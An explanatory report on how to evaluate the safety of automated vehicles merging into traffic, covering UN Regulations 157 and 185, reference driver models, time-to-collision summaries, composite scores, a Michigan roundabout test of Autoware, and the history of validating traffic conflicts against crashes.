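Regulation 157 also limits how an automated vehicle's own lane changes may affect other vehicles, and these limits are closer to the decision in a merge. The automated vehicle should aim not to slow an approaching follower. If it has to, the follower must not need to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², and the gap between them must never be shorter than the distance the automated vehicle travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the follower starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated vehicle's tyre crosses the line. This delay increases to 1.4 seconds if the automated vehicle did not have the follower fully in view for at least one second of its sideways movement before crossing.

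The merging vehicle in the example travels 25 m in one second, so it would break this rule as soon as it entered with 20 m behind it. If it stayed at 25 m/s, it would need a lag gap of about 31 m with the shorter delay and 36 m with the longer one. Both are close to the 38 m that corresponds to Bham's average critical lag gap and far below the 100 m that RSS requires with its starting values.

The full rule forbids the example merge because it does not meet the minimum distance. The follower would need to brake at only 0.63 m/s², so an evaluator who adopted only the 3.0 m/s² braking limit would pass the merge.

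The limits also depend on urgency. If the driver fails to take over when asked, the system can change lanes to reach a safe place to stop, and the braking limit for the follower rises to 3.7 m/s².

### Two reference drivers and how they performed

For other encounters, Regulation 157 offers as guidance two simulated drivers, both meant to represent a "competent and careful" person. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the evaluator can treat that collision as preventable. This approach doesn't penalise an automated vehicle for crashes that nobody could have avoided, but it depends on how well the simulated driver represents a person.

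The first reference driver, the CCDM, detects a cut-in when the other vehicle moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds, with a deceleration of up to 7.6 m/s². In the example merge, it would start braking hard two seconds after entry and end up about 7 m behind the merging vehicle.

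The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts the other vehicle's path and brakes in proportion to the risk. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² while a danger is developing and up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both reference drivers on 38 real cut-ins. The recordings came from SHRP2, a US project that monitored the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, a driver braked suddenly for a slower vehicle cutting in and avoided a collision. The researchers replaced the driver's braking with each reference driver's response.

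| Outcome in 38 cut-ins | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later without colliding | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

All three CCDM collisions involved a vehicle that moved sideways quickly. The CCDM waits until the vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways, and then for a fixed delay, so it cannot react sooner to a more urgent cut-in. The FSM braked more than two seconds before the person in five cases, and in one of the 38 it braked for a vehicle still two lanes away.

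Because of these errors, a regulator who relied on the CCDM could excuse an automated vehicle for a collision that a person would have avoided, and one who relied on the FSM could judge a collision preventable when no person would have reacted in time. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

The test favours the human drivers because the sample contains only encounters in which they succeeded. Another competent driver might have crashed in some of them. The researchers also excluded distracted drivers, although two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, which probably made the group less experienced than average. The CCDM's late braking is still a concern, because in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, it did so later than the human driver.

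The researchers also simulated the 38 cut-ins with nobody braking, and 14 ended without contact. SHRP2 had classed all of them as near-crashes, partly because the drivers braked hard. A driver's reaction can therefore make an encounter look closer to a collision than it was.

### What UN Regulation 185 requires

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but it is not yet in force. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months.

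The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and report certain occurrences. The draft relies more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

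A parallel global regulation covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft regulation required that driving behaviour not cause a collision but set no quantitative performance requirements.

This approach lets a manufacturer choose thresholds that suit a particular road and vehicle, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether those thresholds are strict enough. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, objected that comparison with a competent and careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Chalmers results support this objection, since two official models of such a driver differed on when to brake.

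Making a follower slow down would not in itself break the new rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a British proposal for the accompanying guidance treats joining from an on-ramp as normal interaction with traffic, even if other road users have to adapt their speed.

### Whether manufacturers must report near misses

Regulation 185 does not appear to create a general duty to report near misses, but it has its own list of reportable occurrences in an annex. According to Consumer Reports, the draft global regulation provides for prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

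One of the listed occurrences is a failure to meet the driving requirements, so a near miss could qualify if it shows such a failure. A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* would remove "collision" as an example of this failure, because the automated vehicle does not cause every collision it is involved in.

Other near misses fall outside the list. When a system cannot continue driving, it falls back to a lower-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside. *ADS* (2026), from the engineering body SAE, notes that if the vehicle reaches that state, the text does not require a report of conflicts that occurred on the way. Industry groups also say the reporting thresholds are based on the triggers for event data recorders, which save data around a crash. A close merge without contact would probably not trigger a recorder.

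The European Commission is exploring a larger role for near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission's October 2026 paper treats them as leading indicators, or warnings that come before crashes. In SHRP2 data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for TTC. An area of 0.883 means that ranking by distance would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

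An evaluator cannot use this figure to choose a threshold, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds. The figure also depends on how long before impact the measurements were taken, since the distance is zero at the moment of contact in every crash.

### How averages can hide the worst merges

Once an evaluator has a value for every merge, the summary can still mislead. Suppose three versions of an automated vehicle's software each complete the same ten merges, with these minimum TTCs in seconds:

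| Version | Minimum TTCs, lowest first | Mean | Lowest | Below 1.5 s | Below 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10% | 70% |
| B | 0.5, 1.6, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| C | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 4.0, 4.4, 4.8, 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 40% | 40% |

The two closest merges are closer under version B than under version A, and one now comes within half a second of a collision. A developer who switched to version B could still report that the mean TTC had risen by almost a second, because TTC rose in the eight merges that were already comfortable, where the extra time makes no one noticeably safer.

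The lowest value shows version B's worst merge, but it does not distinguish A, which has one merge at 1.4 seconds, from C, which has four. It also tends to fall as testing continues. If 1% of merges have a TTC below one second, a test of ten merges has about a 10% chance of including one, while a test of 1,000 almost certainly will. A vehicle can therefore look more dangerous just because its test was longer. A single tracking error can also set the minimum for the whole test.

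The share of merges below 1.5 seconds distinguishes version A from C but not from B, because 1.4 and 0.5 seconds count equally. At a threshold of 3.5 seconds, A looks the worst of the three. The share is also imprecise in small tests. One near miss in ten merges is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%.

The full TTC distribution shows all these differences. An evaluator can plot the share of merges with a TTC below each value, so readers can apply their own threshold. With thousands of merges, a few low percentiles can replace the plot, but ten merges are too few to estimate the worst 1%.

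Merges without a TTC need separate treatment. Suppose version A's best merge, with a TTC of 4.0 seconds, improved so much that the vehicles were never on a collision course. It would no longer have a TTC, and the mean would fall from 3.0 to 2.9 seconds even though the merge was safer. The evaluator should therefore report how many merges had no TTC, and should enter collisions as zero instead of leaving them out.

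The choice of summary can change how large an improvement appears. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that slows down where parked cars or buildings might hide other vehicles. Compared with an earlier method, the planner improved average TTC by "1.67 times" and minimum TTC by 0.78 times. A reader who saw only the average would expect a gain more than twice as large as the one in the closest moments.

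### Combining several measures into one score

Li and colleagues in China combined five measures into a score out of 100. They simulated three control programs, V1, V2 and V3, each merging from a ramp at 45 km/h into a lane with two vehicles travelling at 50 km/h. For each measure, a program received a mark of up to 1 for how close it came to the best value. The score is the weighted average of these marks.

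| Measure | Weight | Best value | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 13.6% | 4.0 s | 5.26 s | 3.42 s | 3.36 s |
| PET | 26.2% | 3.4 s | 2.95 s | 2.37 s | 3.44 s |
| Distance | 32.4% | 17 m | 15.11 m | 17.06 m | 14.45 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 13.9% | Lowest in the test | 0.15 m/s² | 0.19 m/s² | 0.17 m/s² |
| Lane-change time | 13.9% | 2.3 s | 3.16 s | 3.48 s | 3.04 s |
| Score | | | 65.1 | 59.8 | 70.2 |

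The method calculates the weights from the data, giving a measure more weight if its values vary more and overlap less with the other measures. Li and colleagues chose it to avoid relying on experts' opinions, but it doesn't link the weights to injuries or crashes. A measure could therefore receive a large weight because it varies a great deal, even if it matters little for safety.

V1 has the highest TTC but the lowest mark for it, 0.54, because 5.26 seconds is furthest from 4.0. Marking this way makes sense for measuring how closely a vehicle resembles typical drivers, but not for measuring safety. If V1 received full marks for TTC, its score would rise to 71.4 and it would come first.

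V2's distance is within 6 cm of the best value, but its mark for distance is only 0.66. A full mark would raise V2's score to 70.9, also enough for first place if the other scores stayed the same. Any of the three programs can therefore come first, depending on one detail of the scoring. The differences between them are too sensitive to the scoring to support a ranking, especially from a single scenario.

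An evaluator who needs one verdict can instead require a merge to pass a separate limit on every measure, so that a good value cannot compensate for a bad one. The example merge passes both of Laughter's limits but fails the one-second distance rule in Regulation 157, so it fails overall. However, every additional limit creates another chance of a false alarm.

### When a planner optimises the measure that judges it

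Developers often build a safety measure into a planner's objective, or adjust the planner's settings until the measure improves. The measure is then weaker evidence of safety, because it can improve without collisions becoming less likely.

In the example merge, a planner designed for safety only by keeping the follower's TTC high could enter the gap dangerously close to the leader. The leader is faster, so there is no TTC on that side with which to detect the problem. A planner can also avoid low TTCs altogether by rejecting every gap.

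Thresholds can also distort training. If training deducts a point for every merge with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, raising a merge's TTC from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds removes the deduction, but raising it from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds doesn't change the score. The planner is therefore rewarded for improving its worst merges only if their TTC reaches 1.5 seconds. An evaluator can check the TTC distribution for a cluster of merges just above the threshold, which is a warning sign of this problem.

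The score used by Li and colleagues would reward a planner for reducing its safety margin. A developer could gain up to six points for V1 by lowering its TTC from 5.26 to 4.0 seconds.

The planner that Jia and colleagues tested is a milder case. It minimises a total cost that penalises being close to visible obstacles and driving fast where hidden vehicles are likely. The cost does not include TTC, but slowing down and keeping away from obstacles both tend to raise it. The improvement in TTC shows that the planner does what its designers intended, but it is weaker evidence that the planner would prevent types of crashes that the cost does not describe.

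Puphal and colleagues, whose planner also minimises predicted risk, dealt with a similar overlap by counting missed gaps as well as measuring the smallest distance to other vehicles. This let readers see the drawback of the planner's caution.

Evaluators can protect a measure by keeping it out of training and tuning, and by testing on merges that the developers have not seen. Keeping TTC out is difficult because it is widely known and almost any planner that avoids collisions will affect it. Evaluators can also judge the vehicle on several measures that are hard to improve together, such as the lead gap, the lag gap and the waiting time.

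### A minimum set of results to report

A merging evaluation should report at least the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Merges attempted, completed and aborted | Rates need a denominator, and completed merges alone hide failures |
| Source of the merges and behaviour of the other drivers | Simulated drivers who always yield, or never do, change every result |
| Collisions, with type, closing speed and the manoeuvre before impact | They are the harm itself, and fault is hard to judge from the point of contact |
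| Lead gap, lag gap and all three speeds at entry | Readers can recalculate TTC, time gap and required deceleration |
| Distribution of minimum TTC to leader and follower, with the number undefined | Averages hide the worst merges, and missing values distort them |
| Shortest time gap on each side and how long it lasted | TTC misses vehicles that travel close together at equal speed |
| Follower's required braking, actual braking and loss of speed | The merging vehicle may avoid a collision only because someone else reacts |
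| Gaps refused, waiting time and lane remaining at entry | A vehicle can look safe by refusing to merge |
| Every threshold, its origin and the date someone chose it | A threshold chosen after the test can produce almost any count |
| Measures used to train or tune the planner | Improvement on those measures is weaker evidence |
| The same results for human drivers on the same road | Without them, nobody can tell whether a near-miss rate is high |

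A roundabout evaluation should use predicted and observed post-encroachment time (PET) instead of the lane remaining, because a roundabout entry has no lane end and the vehicles' paths cross.

For vehicles in service, Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the miles driven under automated control, whether a system failed, whether the vehicle was outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether a remote operator was involved. If a remote operator helps a vehicle at the end of a ramp, the data may show a safe merge that the vehicle's software could not have completed alone.

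## Reading a full test: merging at a roundabout

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who developed the importance-sampling method for estimating crash rates, published a full assessment of the automated driving system Autoware.Universe. This open-source software is designed to drive a car without human supervision under limited conditions. The researchers tested it mainly in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track, which has three roundabouts.

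The assessment has two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding when another vehicle cuts in or turning left across traffic. The Driving Intelligence Test sends the car round a route in simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. According to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023), researchers had begun an earlier form of this two-part test on a shuttle supplied by May Mobility.

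Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Its eight failures included both roundabout skills: entering a roundabout, and responding to another vehicle that enters.

### How the researchers graded the cases

Each skill has a set of prepared cases with different starting distances and speeds. The researchers calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision in each case, then compared it with how hard people brake in recorded traffic. For roundabouts they used drone recordings of German drivers. The levels for entering a roundabout are:

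| Level | Braking needed | Share of recorded human braking that was harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.33 m/s² | More than 80% |
| Low | 0.33 to 2.48 m/s² | 10 to 80% |
| Medium | 2.48 to 5.59 m/s² | 1 to 10% |
| High | 5.59 to 7.06 m/s² | Less than 1% |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the assumed limit on a dry road |

A car can also avoid a collision at a roundabout by speeding up, so they graded the required acceleration the same way. For cut-ins, the low-risk level runs from 0.27 to 1.96 m/s². An automated follower in the example merge would need to brake at 0.63 m/s², so the merge would be low risk on this scale, although the scale comes from urban driving.

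The researchers left out trivial and infeasible cases and sampled the harder levels more densely. The collision rates below therefore apply to encounters chosen to be difficult, not to ordinary driving.

Each case ran three times because the software and the simulator both vary between runs. The verdict depends only on collisions. A case fails if any of its runs has a collision, and the skill fails if any case fails.

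The researchers chose enough cases to certify a skill with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that a car that passes one case would also pass similar ones, with fewer cases counting as similar when the case is harder, according to the first part of the study by Liu and colleagues. The roundabout entry results cast doubt on this assumption. The car collided in four of the 40 cases, but in three of those four it avoided a collision in at least one of the three runs. Passing a case once therefore does not guarantee passing it again, let alone passing similar cases. Even with three runs, a case with a one-in-three chance of a collision per run would produce no collisions about 30% of the time.

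### Sorting runs by caution

Liu and colleagues also classified each collision-free run as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. They consider both extremes undesirable. Small margins can alarm other road users, while unexpectedly early or hard braking can cause someone to hit the car from behind.

These are three of the main measures for roundabouts:

| Measure | Aggressive | Normal | Ultra-conservative |
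|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Below 1.0 s | 1.5 to 2.0 s | 5.0 s or more |
| Car's smallest distance from the conflict area while the other vehicle is in it | Below 0.5 m | 3 to 8 m | 15 m or more |
| TTC score | 1.5 or more | 0 to 1 | Below −0.5 |

Each run takes the category of its least cautious result, so a run with a comfortable PET but an aggressive TTC counts as aggressive. The researchers based the PET limits on earlier studies but chose most of the distance limits themselves to suit their vehicles and cases.

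The TTC score compares the run's minimum TTC with two calculated values. TTC₀ is the minimum TTC if the car had braked immediately, and TTC₁.₅ is the minimum if it had waited 1.5 seconds, which represents a typical human delay:

TTC score = (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC_min) / (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC₁.₅)

Suppose the minimum TTC would be 3.0 seconds with immediate braking and 1.5 seconds with delayed braking. A run with a minimum TTC of 2.0 seconds scores 0.58 (normal), one with 1.0 second scores 1.58 (aggressive), and one with 4.5 seconds scores −0.58 (ultra-conservative). Unlike a fixed threshold, the score accounts for the difficulty of the case, because a TTC of 1.0 second may be the best any driver could achieve in a harder case.

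### Entering the roundabout

In this test, the Autoware car approaches the roundabout at 5 m/s while another vehicle circulates. The Autoware car collided in 8 of 120 runs. The eight runs that ended in a collision started with a TTC of 1.22 to 1.43 seconds, and every collision-free run started with a TTC of at least 1.95 seconds.

The reported TTC, however, appears to be the time the car needed to reach the conflict area, regardless of where the other vehicle was, which is not TTC in the usual sense. In the eight collisions, the car started 6.1 to 7.2 m from the conflict area, and dividing those distances by 5 m/s gives almost exactly the reported times.

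The car began braking after 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, which is fast by the researchers' standards, but at 5 m/s it travelled 2 to 3 m in that time. It then needed to brake at 3.44 to 4.14 m/s² to stop 0.75 m short of the conflict area, but it averaged only 2.58 to 2.97 m/s². From 5 m/s, the required rates would stop the car in 3.0 to 3.6 m, while its actual rates would take 4.2 to 4.8 m. If it had braked at its actual rates without the initial delay, it would have stopped before the conflict area every time.

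In most of the other runs, the car braked too hard. Stopping 0.75 m short would have required only 0.38 to 1.85 m/s², but the car's median braking was 2.47 m/s². In 85 of the 112 collision-free runs, it braked harder than necessary even to stop 4 m short. The car seems to have braked at roughly 2.5 m/s² in most runs, regardless of how much was needed. This was too hard for easy cases and too gentle for the most difficult ones, so an average across all runs would not show either fault.

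Of the 120 runs, 94 were rated conservative or ultra-conservative before the conflict ended, and none was rated aggressive. Some of this apparent caution comes from the scoring. In 85 collision-free runs, the circulating vehicle never reached the conflict area during the test, and the researchers automatically scored the car's distance from it as ultra-conservative. These runs also had no PET to measure. The 83 runs rated normal after the encounter in the summary of results have an ultra-conservative PET in the detailed analysis. The braking figures are better evidence of excessive caution because they describe what the car did.

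### Responding to a vehicle that enters

In the other roundabout test, the Autoware car is already circulating, normally at about 4.5 m/s, and has priority. Another vehicle enters in front of it. The cars collided in 102 of 222 runs, or 46%.

Here the initial TTC did not separate collision runs from collision-free runs. It ranged from 0.95 to 7.4 seconds in the collision runs and from 1.72 to 8.0 seconds in the collision-free runs.

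Reaction time alone makes the car's braking look better than it was. The car started braking within 1.5 seconds in 82 of the 102 collisions, but in 96 of the 102 its average deceleration was no more than 0.5 m/s², while the median required deceleration was 4.8 m/s². Barely touching the brake counts as a reaction, so an evaluator who measured only when braking began would miss the main fault, which was weak braking. A mean of the required decelerations would be useless because of values like the largest, 446 m/s². That is about 63 times the assumed limit of the brakes, presumably because the car started braking with almost no distance left.

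The researchers saw similar behaviour on the simulated route. The car responded to an entering vehicle only once it was in the car's path, even if the other driver showed no sign of stopping. The car had the right of way, but a careful driver would still have slowed down.

By TTC score, half of the 120 collision-free runs were aggressive. The car hardly braked in these 60 runs (median 0.03 m/s²), so it contributed little to avoiding a collision. When the researchers combined all the measures, 118 of the 120 runs were aggressive.

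The second figure probably exaggerates the danger. In 47 runs, the Autoware car left the conflict area up to 1.7 seconds before the other vehicle entered. The researchers record PET as negative when the Autoware car goes first, so all of these runs fall below their aggressive limit of 1.0 second. If they had ignored the sign, a PET of 1.7 seconds would have been normal. Other drivers would also expect a vehicle with priority to go first.

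TTC and PET rank some of these runs in opposite order. In the 46 runs with a conservative TTC score, the car either cleared the conflict area no more than 0.3 seconds before the other vehicle entered it or overlapped with that vehicle there. In 15 other runs, which had assertive or aggressive TTC scores, the car yielded and entered the conflict area at least 4.9 seconds after the other vehicle had left. An evaluator using only one of these measures could misjudge which runs were closest.

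### Passing with small margins

The car passed a test in which a vehicle ahead drifts into its lane from an adjacent lane. It had no collisions in 108 runs, but 55 runs (51%) were aggressive before the encroachment ended. The table lists this result alongside those from both roundabout tests and the cut-in test.

| Test | Collisions | Verdict | Aggressive | Conservative or ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
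| Entering a roundabout | 8 of 120 | Fail | 0% | 78% |
| Responding to an entering vehicle | 102 of 222 | Fail | 53% | 0.5% |
| Lane encroachment in the same direction | 0 of 108 | Pass | 51% | 34% |
| Cut-in | 0 of 108 | Pass | 3% | 81% |

The categories show that the car usually kept wide margins when entering the roundabout but failed in a few hard cases. In the lane encroachment tests, it often came very close to the other vehicle without touching it. The verdicts alone would suggest that the car handled encroachment better than the roundabout. Even if the 108 runs were independent, they would be compatible with a collision rate of almost 3% in cases like these.

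The aggressive ratings for lane encroachment come mostly from the gap ratio, which is the smallest gap divided by the gap at the start. A ratio below 0.2 is rated aggressive. In 31 runs the ratio was negative because the front of the Autoware car had passed the rear of the other vehicle, so only the sideways distance between them prevented a sideswipe.

TTC gives a much more reassuring result, with 66% of the runs rated ultra-conservative, but it can fail to flag vehicles that are very close together. The gap ratio can also mislead. In 73 of the 108 runs, the starting gap was below 2 m, so it had little room to shrink. In all 55 runs with an aggressive ratio, the car began braking within 0.2 seconds, usually at a typical rate. An aggressive ratio therefore means that the vehicles came close together, not necessarily that the car was driving riskily.

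### Collisions and near misses that the scores misjudge

In 57 runs with an entering vehicle, PET was zero because the vehicles were in the conflict area at the same time, but they occupied different parts of it and did not touch. The researchers also assign a PET of zero to the 102 runs that ended in a collision, so 159 runs have the same PET.

They similarly assign every collision a TTC score of 5, the worst on their scale, so collisions always appear at the dangerous end of their graphs, whatever happened beforehand. This is a reasonable way to include collisions in the results, but it is not evidence that the score predicts them. Testing that requires values from before the collision.

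Average braking also fails in two cases that involve an entering vehicle. The researchers graded both as low-risk, but the car collided in all six runs. The two vehicles approached almost side by side. The Autoware car went first, but it started braking about 3 m before the conflict point and slowed from more than 4 m/s to about 0.5 m/s just beyond it. The other vehicle, travelling at about 2 m/s, then hit the Autoware car from behind.

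The car's mistake was braking after it had committed to going first, but the braking score measures whether a car brakes hard enough to stop before the conflict area. In one case the three runs ranged from normal to aggressive, and in the other they were conservative or ultra-conservative. The car would also avoid blame under the fault rule in *AETHER*.

The simulation probably made these six collisions more likely. In the earlier version of the study by Liu and colleagues, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and does not react once a case begins, which makes the cases easier to repeat on a track. A human driver closing at less than 2 m/s would often brake in time. Even without these six runs, the collision rate would be 44%, but a driver who saw the circulating car might also have avoided some of the remaining collisions.

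A test of right turns shows another weakness of average braking. The car collided in 36 of 111 runs, although its average braking was 1.20 to 1.68 m/s² and the braking it needed was 1.04 to 2.18 m/s². Half of these collisions were scored as normal braking and none as aggressive. The car had braked gently at first, then lost most of its speed in the last second. An evaluator needs the braking over time to see this, because braking too late can produce the same average as braking early enough.

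### The simulated crash rate

Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles on the simulated route, or about once every 332 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is 3.00 per million miles, so Autoware's is about 1,000 times higher. The estimate comes from around 3,500 laps with importance sampling.

Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, which is close to the real rate, but the researchers had adjusted the drivers' errors to match Michigan's crash records. The agreement shows that the adjustment worked, although it doesn't show that the simulation would correctly predict crashes elsewhere. Unreported minor collisions could explain part of the difference between Autoware and human drivers, but hardly a factor of 1,000.

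The crash rate also leaves out some failures. According to the earlier version by Liu and colleagues, the researchers excluded laps in which the car got stuck. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the Autoware car could try to plan a new path, hit a software error and stay stopped. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. A car that blocks a roundabout has failed to merge safely, but it would not raise the crash rate unless someone hit it.

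This figure also isn't a collision rate for merging, because the route includes junctions and ordinary streets, and fewer than 10% of real crashes happen at roundabouts.

### How far the results apply

The merging results cover only one version of Autoware, which the researchers acknowledge may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on the track, and it passed all ten cases. Those cases involved a vehicle turning left across the Tesla's path and a pedestrian crossing the road, so they provide no evidence about merging.

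The Autoware results may not apply to other versions of the software. In the May 2025 version of the study, the car also passed 6 of the 14 skill tests, but four verdicts were the opposite of those in the 2026 version, which doesn't explain the changes. In the 2025 version, the car passed roundabout entry in all 40 cases and the test of turning left across traffic, but failed the tests for cut-ins and lane encroachment. Both versions of the study report the same crash rate and number of laps, so the rate appears to date from 2025 and may not apply to the software that produced the new verdicts.

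The Autoware Foundation's *Roundabout Behavior Velocity Module* describes software for single-lane roundabouts that predicts the paths of circulating vehicles and stops the car before the entry if it predicts a conflict. The Michigan study does not report whether the tested car used the module, so a developer cannot tell whether it would have prevented the eight collisions or was already in use when they happened.

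The researchers also gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles instead of having it detect them with cameras and lidar. In the lane-encroachment test, this allowed the car to start braking at the moment the other vehicle began to move sideways in 83 of 108 runs. A system using its own sensors would need time to detect the movement, and in the runs that began less than 2 m behind the other vehicle, a short delay could have caused a collision.

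None of the 14 skills involves joining a motorway. The Autoware car approached the roundabout at a fifth of the speed of the merging vehicle in the example, and it could stop and wait at the entry. The same weak braking would matter more on an acceleration lane, where the car would have to match the traffic's speed before the lane ended.

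## Checking whether near misses predict collisions

The claim that near misses predict crashes can mean that places with more near misses have more crashes, that drivers or automated systems with more near misses crash more often, or that a particular near miss could have ended in a crash. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a ramp with a short acceleration lane may have many near misses and many crashes, but the drivers who have the near misses may not be the ones who crash. So if an automated vehicle has twice as many near misses per 1,000 merges as human drivers on the same ramp, evidence that ramps with more near misses have more crashes does not show that the vehicle will crash more often than they do.

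### Early studies of conflicts and crashes

Most of the early research compared places. The General Motors researchers who began counting conflicts in the 1960s looked for evasive action, such as braking or swerving. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) points out that brake lights also come on in ordinary driving, so counts based on them include routine slowing as well as emergencies.

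*Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique* (Oppe, 1977) reviewed the literature and found no substantial relation between conflicts and accidents. The relation was stronger when researchers counted only serious conflicts, but few had done so. Oppe also suspected that traffic volume played an important part, since heavier traffic can increase both conflicts and accidents.

Later results were mixed. Davis and colleagues cite studies from 1984 and 1985 that found crashes increased with conflicts in some places, fell as conflicts increased in others, and showed no relation elsewhere. According to *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a University of Nottingham thesis, researchers had until then validated the technique only for junctions on rural dual carriageways.

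Researchers at SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, asked in 1977 whether it was better to judge a site by many conflicts or by few accidents. Many conflicts give a more precise count, but SWOV warned that even a perfectly reliable technique may not be valid. Even if two observers agree on every conflict at a junction, their count may be unrelated to crashes there.

### The Malmö calibration

In 1983, conflict researchers from several countries met in Malmö, Sweden, to find out whether their techniques measured the same thing. Eight teams watched three city junctions at the same time, for about 47 hours over nine days. Between them they recorded 973 conflicts, two of which were minor collisions.

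The British team recorded 379 conflicts and the Swedish team 93, partly because some teams included slight conflicts that they would normally ignore. The teams disagreed mostly about which events to count. When they recorded the same event, they largely agreed on its severity.

Minimum TTC was the best single predictor of the teams' shared severity rating (correlation 0.60), followed by minimum distance (0.55). Adding the type of road users involved to TTC raised the correlation to 0.67. PET had almost no relation to severity. TTC therefore reflects part of what trained observers regard as dangerous, although observers can agree and still be wrong about what leads to crashes.

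Five years of crash records existed for two of the junctions that Grayson and colleagues studied, although they had not set out to validate conflicts against crashes. Every team recorded more conflicts at the junction with more crashes, which the researchers found very encouraging. This is weak evidence, because any team had a 50% chance of putting two junctions in the right order by luck, and all the teams were watching the same traffic. The worse junction had 2.6 times as many crashes in the observed area but only 1.1 to 2.2 times as many conflicts, depending on the team, though the researchers considered these proportions about right.

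The results are less encouraging for the kinds of conflict that occur in merges. At the worse junction, the teams correctly identified right-angle conflicts as the main problem. However, many teams described left-turn, rear-end and weaving conflicts as frequent but minor, and these types accounted for about 40% of the crashes and 22% of the injury crashes. At the third junction, all the teams thought the main problem was drivers turning left across oncoming traffic, but 7 of the 11 crashes between motor vehicles were rear-end collisions.

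### Why correlation is a poor test

The number of crashes that engineers should expect at a site can be written as:

Expected crashes = conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

The ratio is the probability that a conflict ends in a crash. In *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, Hauer and Garder (1986) developed statistical methods for measuring the technique's validity and comparing versions of it. Davis and colleagues explain that the equation is useful for prediction only if engineers can estimate the ratio precisely and it stays stable between places and over time.

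Conflicts and crashes can have a low correlation even if the ratio of expected crashes to conflicts is the same at every ramp. Suppose on-ramps average five crashes a year, about the figure for Washington State, and an evaluator knows the exact number of conflicts at each. If conflicts vary between ramps with a standard deviation of 10%, expected crashes have a standard deviation of 0.5 a year, while chance alone gives each ramp's yearly count a standard deviation of about 2.2. The correlation between conflicts and one year's crashes would be only about 0.22. If the standard deviation of conflicts were 50%, the correlation would be about 0.75, although conflicts would predict the expected number of crashes no better.

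Mixing slight and serious conflicts causes a different problem, because the ratio then depends on the mixture. Early Swedish work, which counted conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, put the ratio at around 1 crash per 100,000 conflicts. Suppose that figure holds for serious conflicts and that only 1 in 10 million slight conflicts ends in a crash:

| Site | Slight conflicts | Serious conflicts | Total | Expected crashes |
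|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 0.020 |
| B | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | 0.055 |

Site B has about half as many conflicts but almost three times as many expected crashes. Differences like this could explain why some early studies found fewer crashes where there were more conflicts.

### Counting conflicts in simulated traffic

Engineers cannot observe conflicts at a junction that has not been built. The US government therefore funded the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), software that reads vehicle paths from a traffic simulator and finds the conflicts in them. Gettman and Head specified the calculations in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*. They treated a crossing conflict as happening at a point and a merging conflict as happening along a line, because merging vehicles go on to share a lane.

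Gettman and Head proposed checking whether the simulated measures matched conflicts observed on real roads. A match would show that the simulator is realistic, but engineers would still need crash records to find out whether simulated or observed conflicts predict crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) compared crash records with simulated morning-peak conflicts at 83 junctions in British Columbia.

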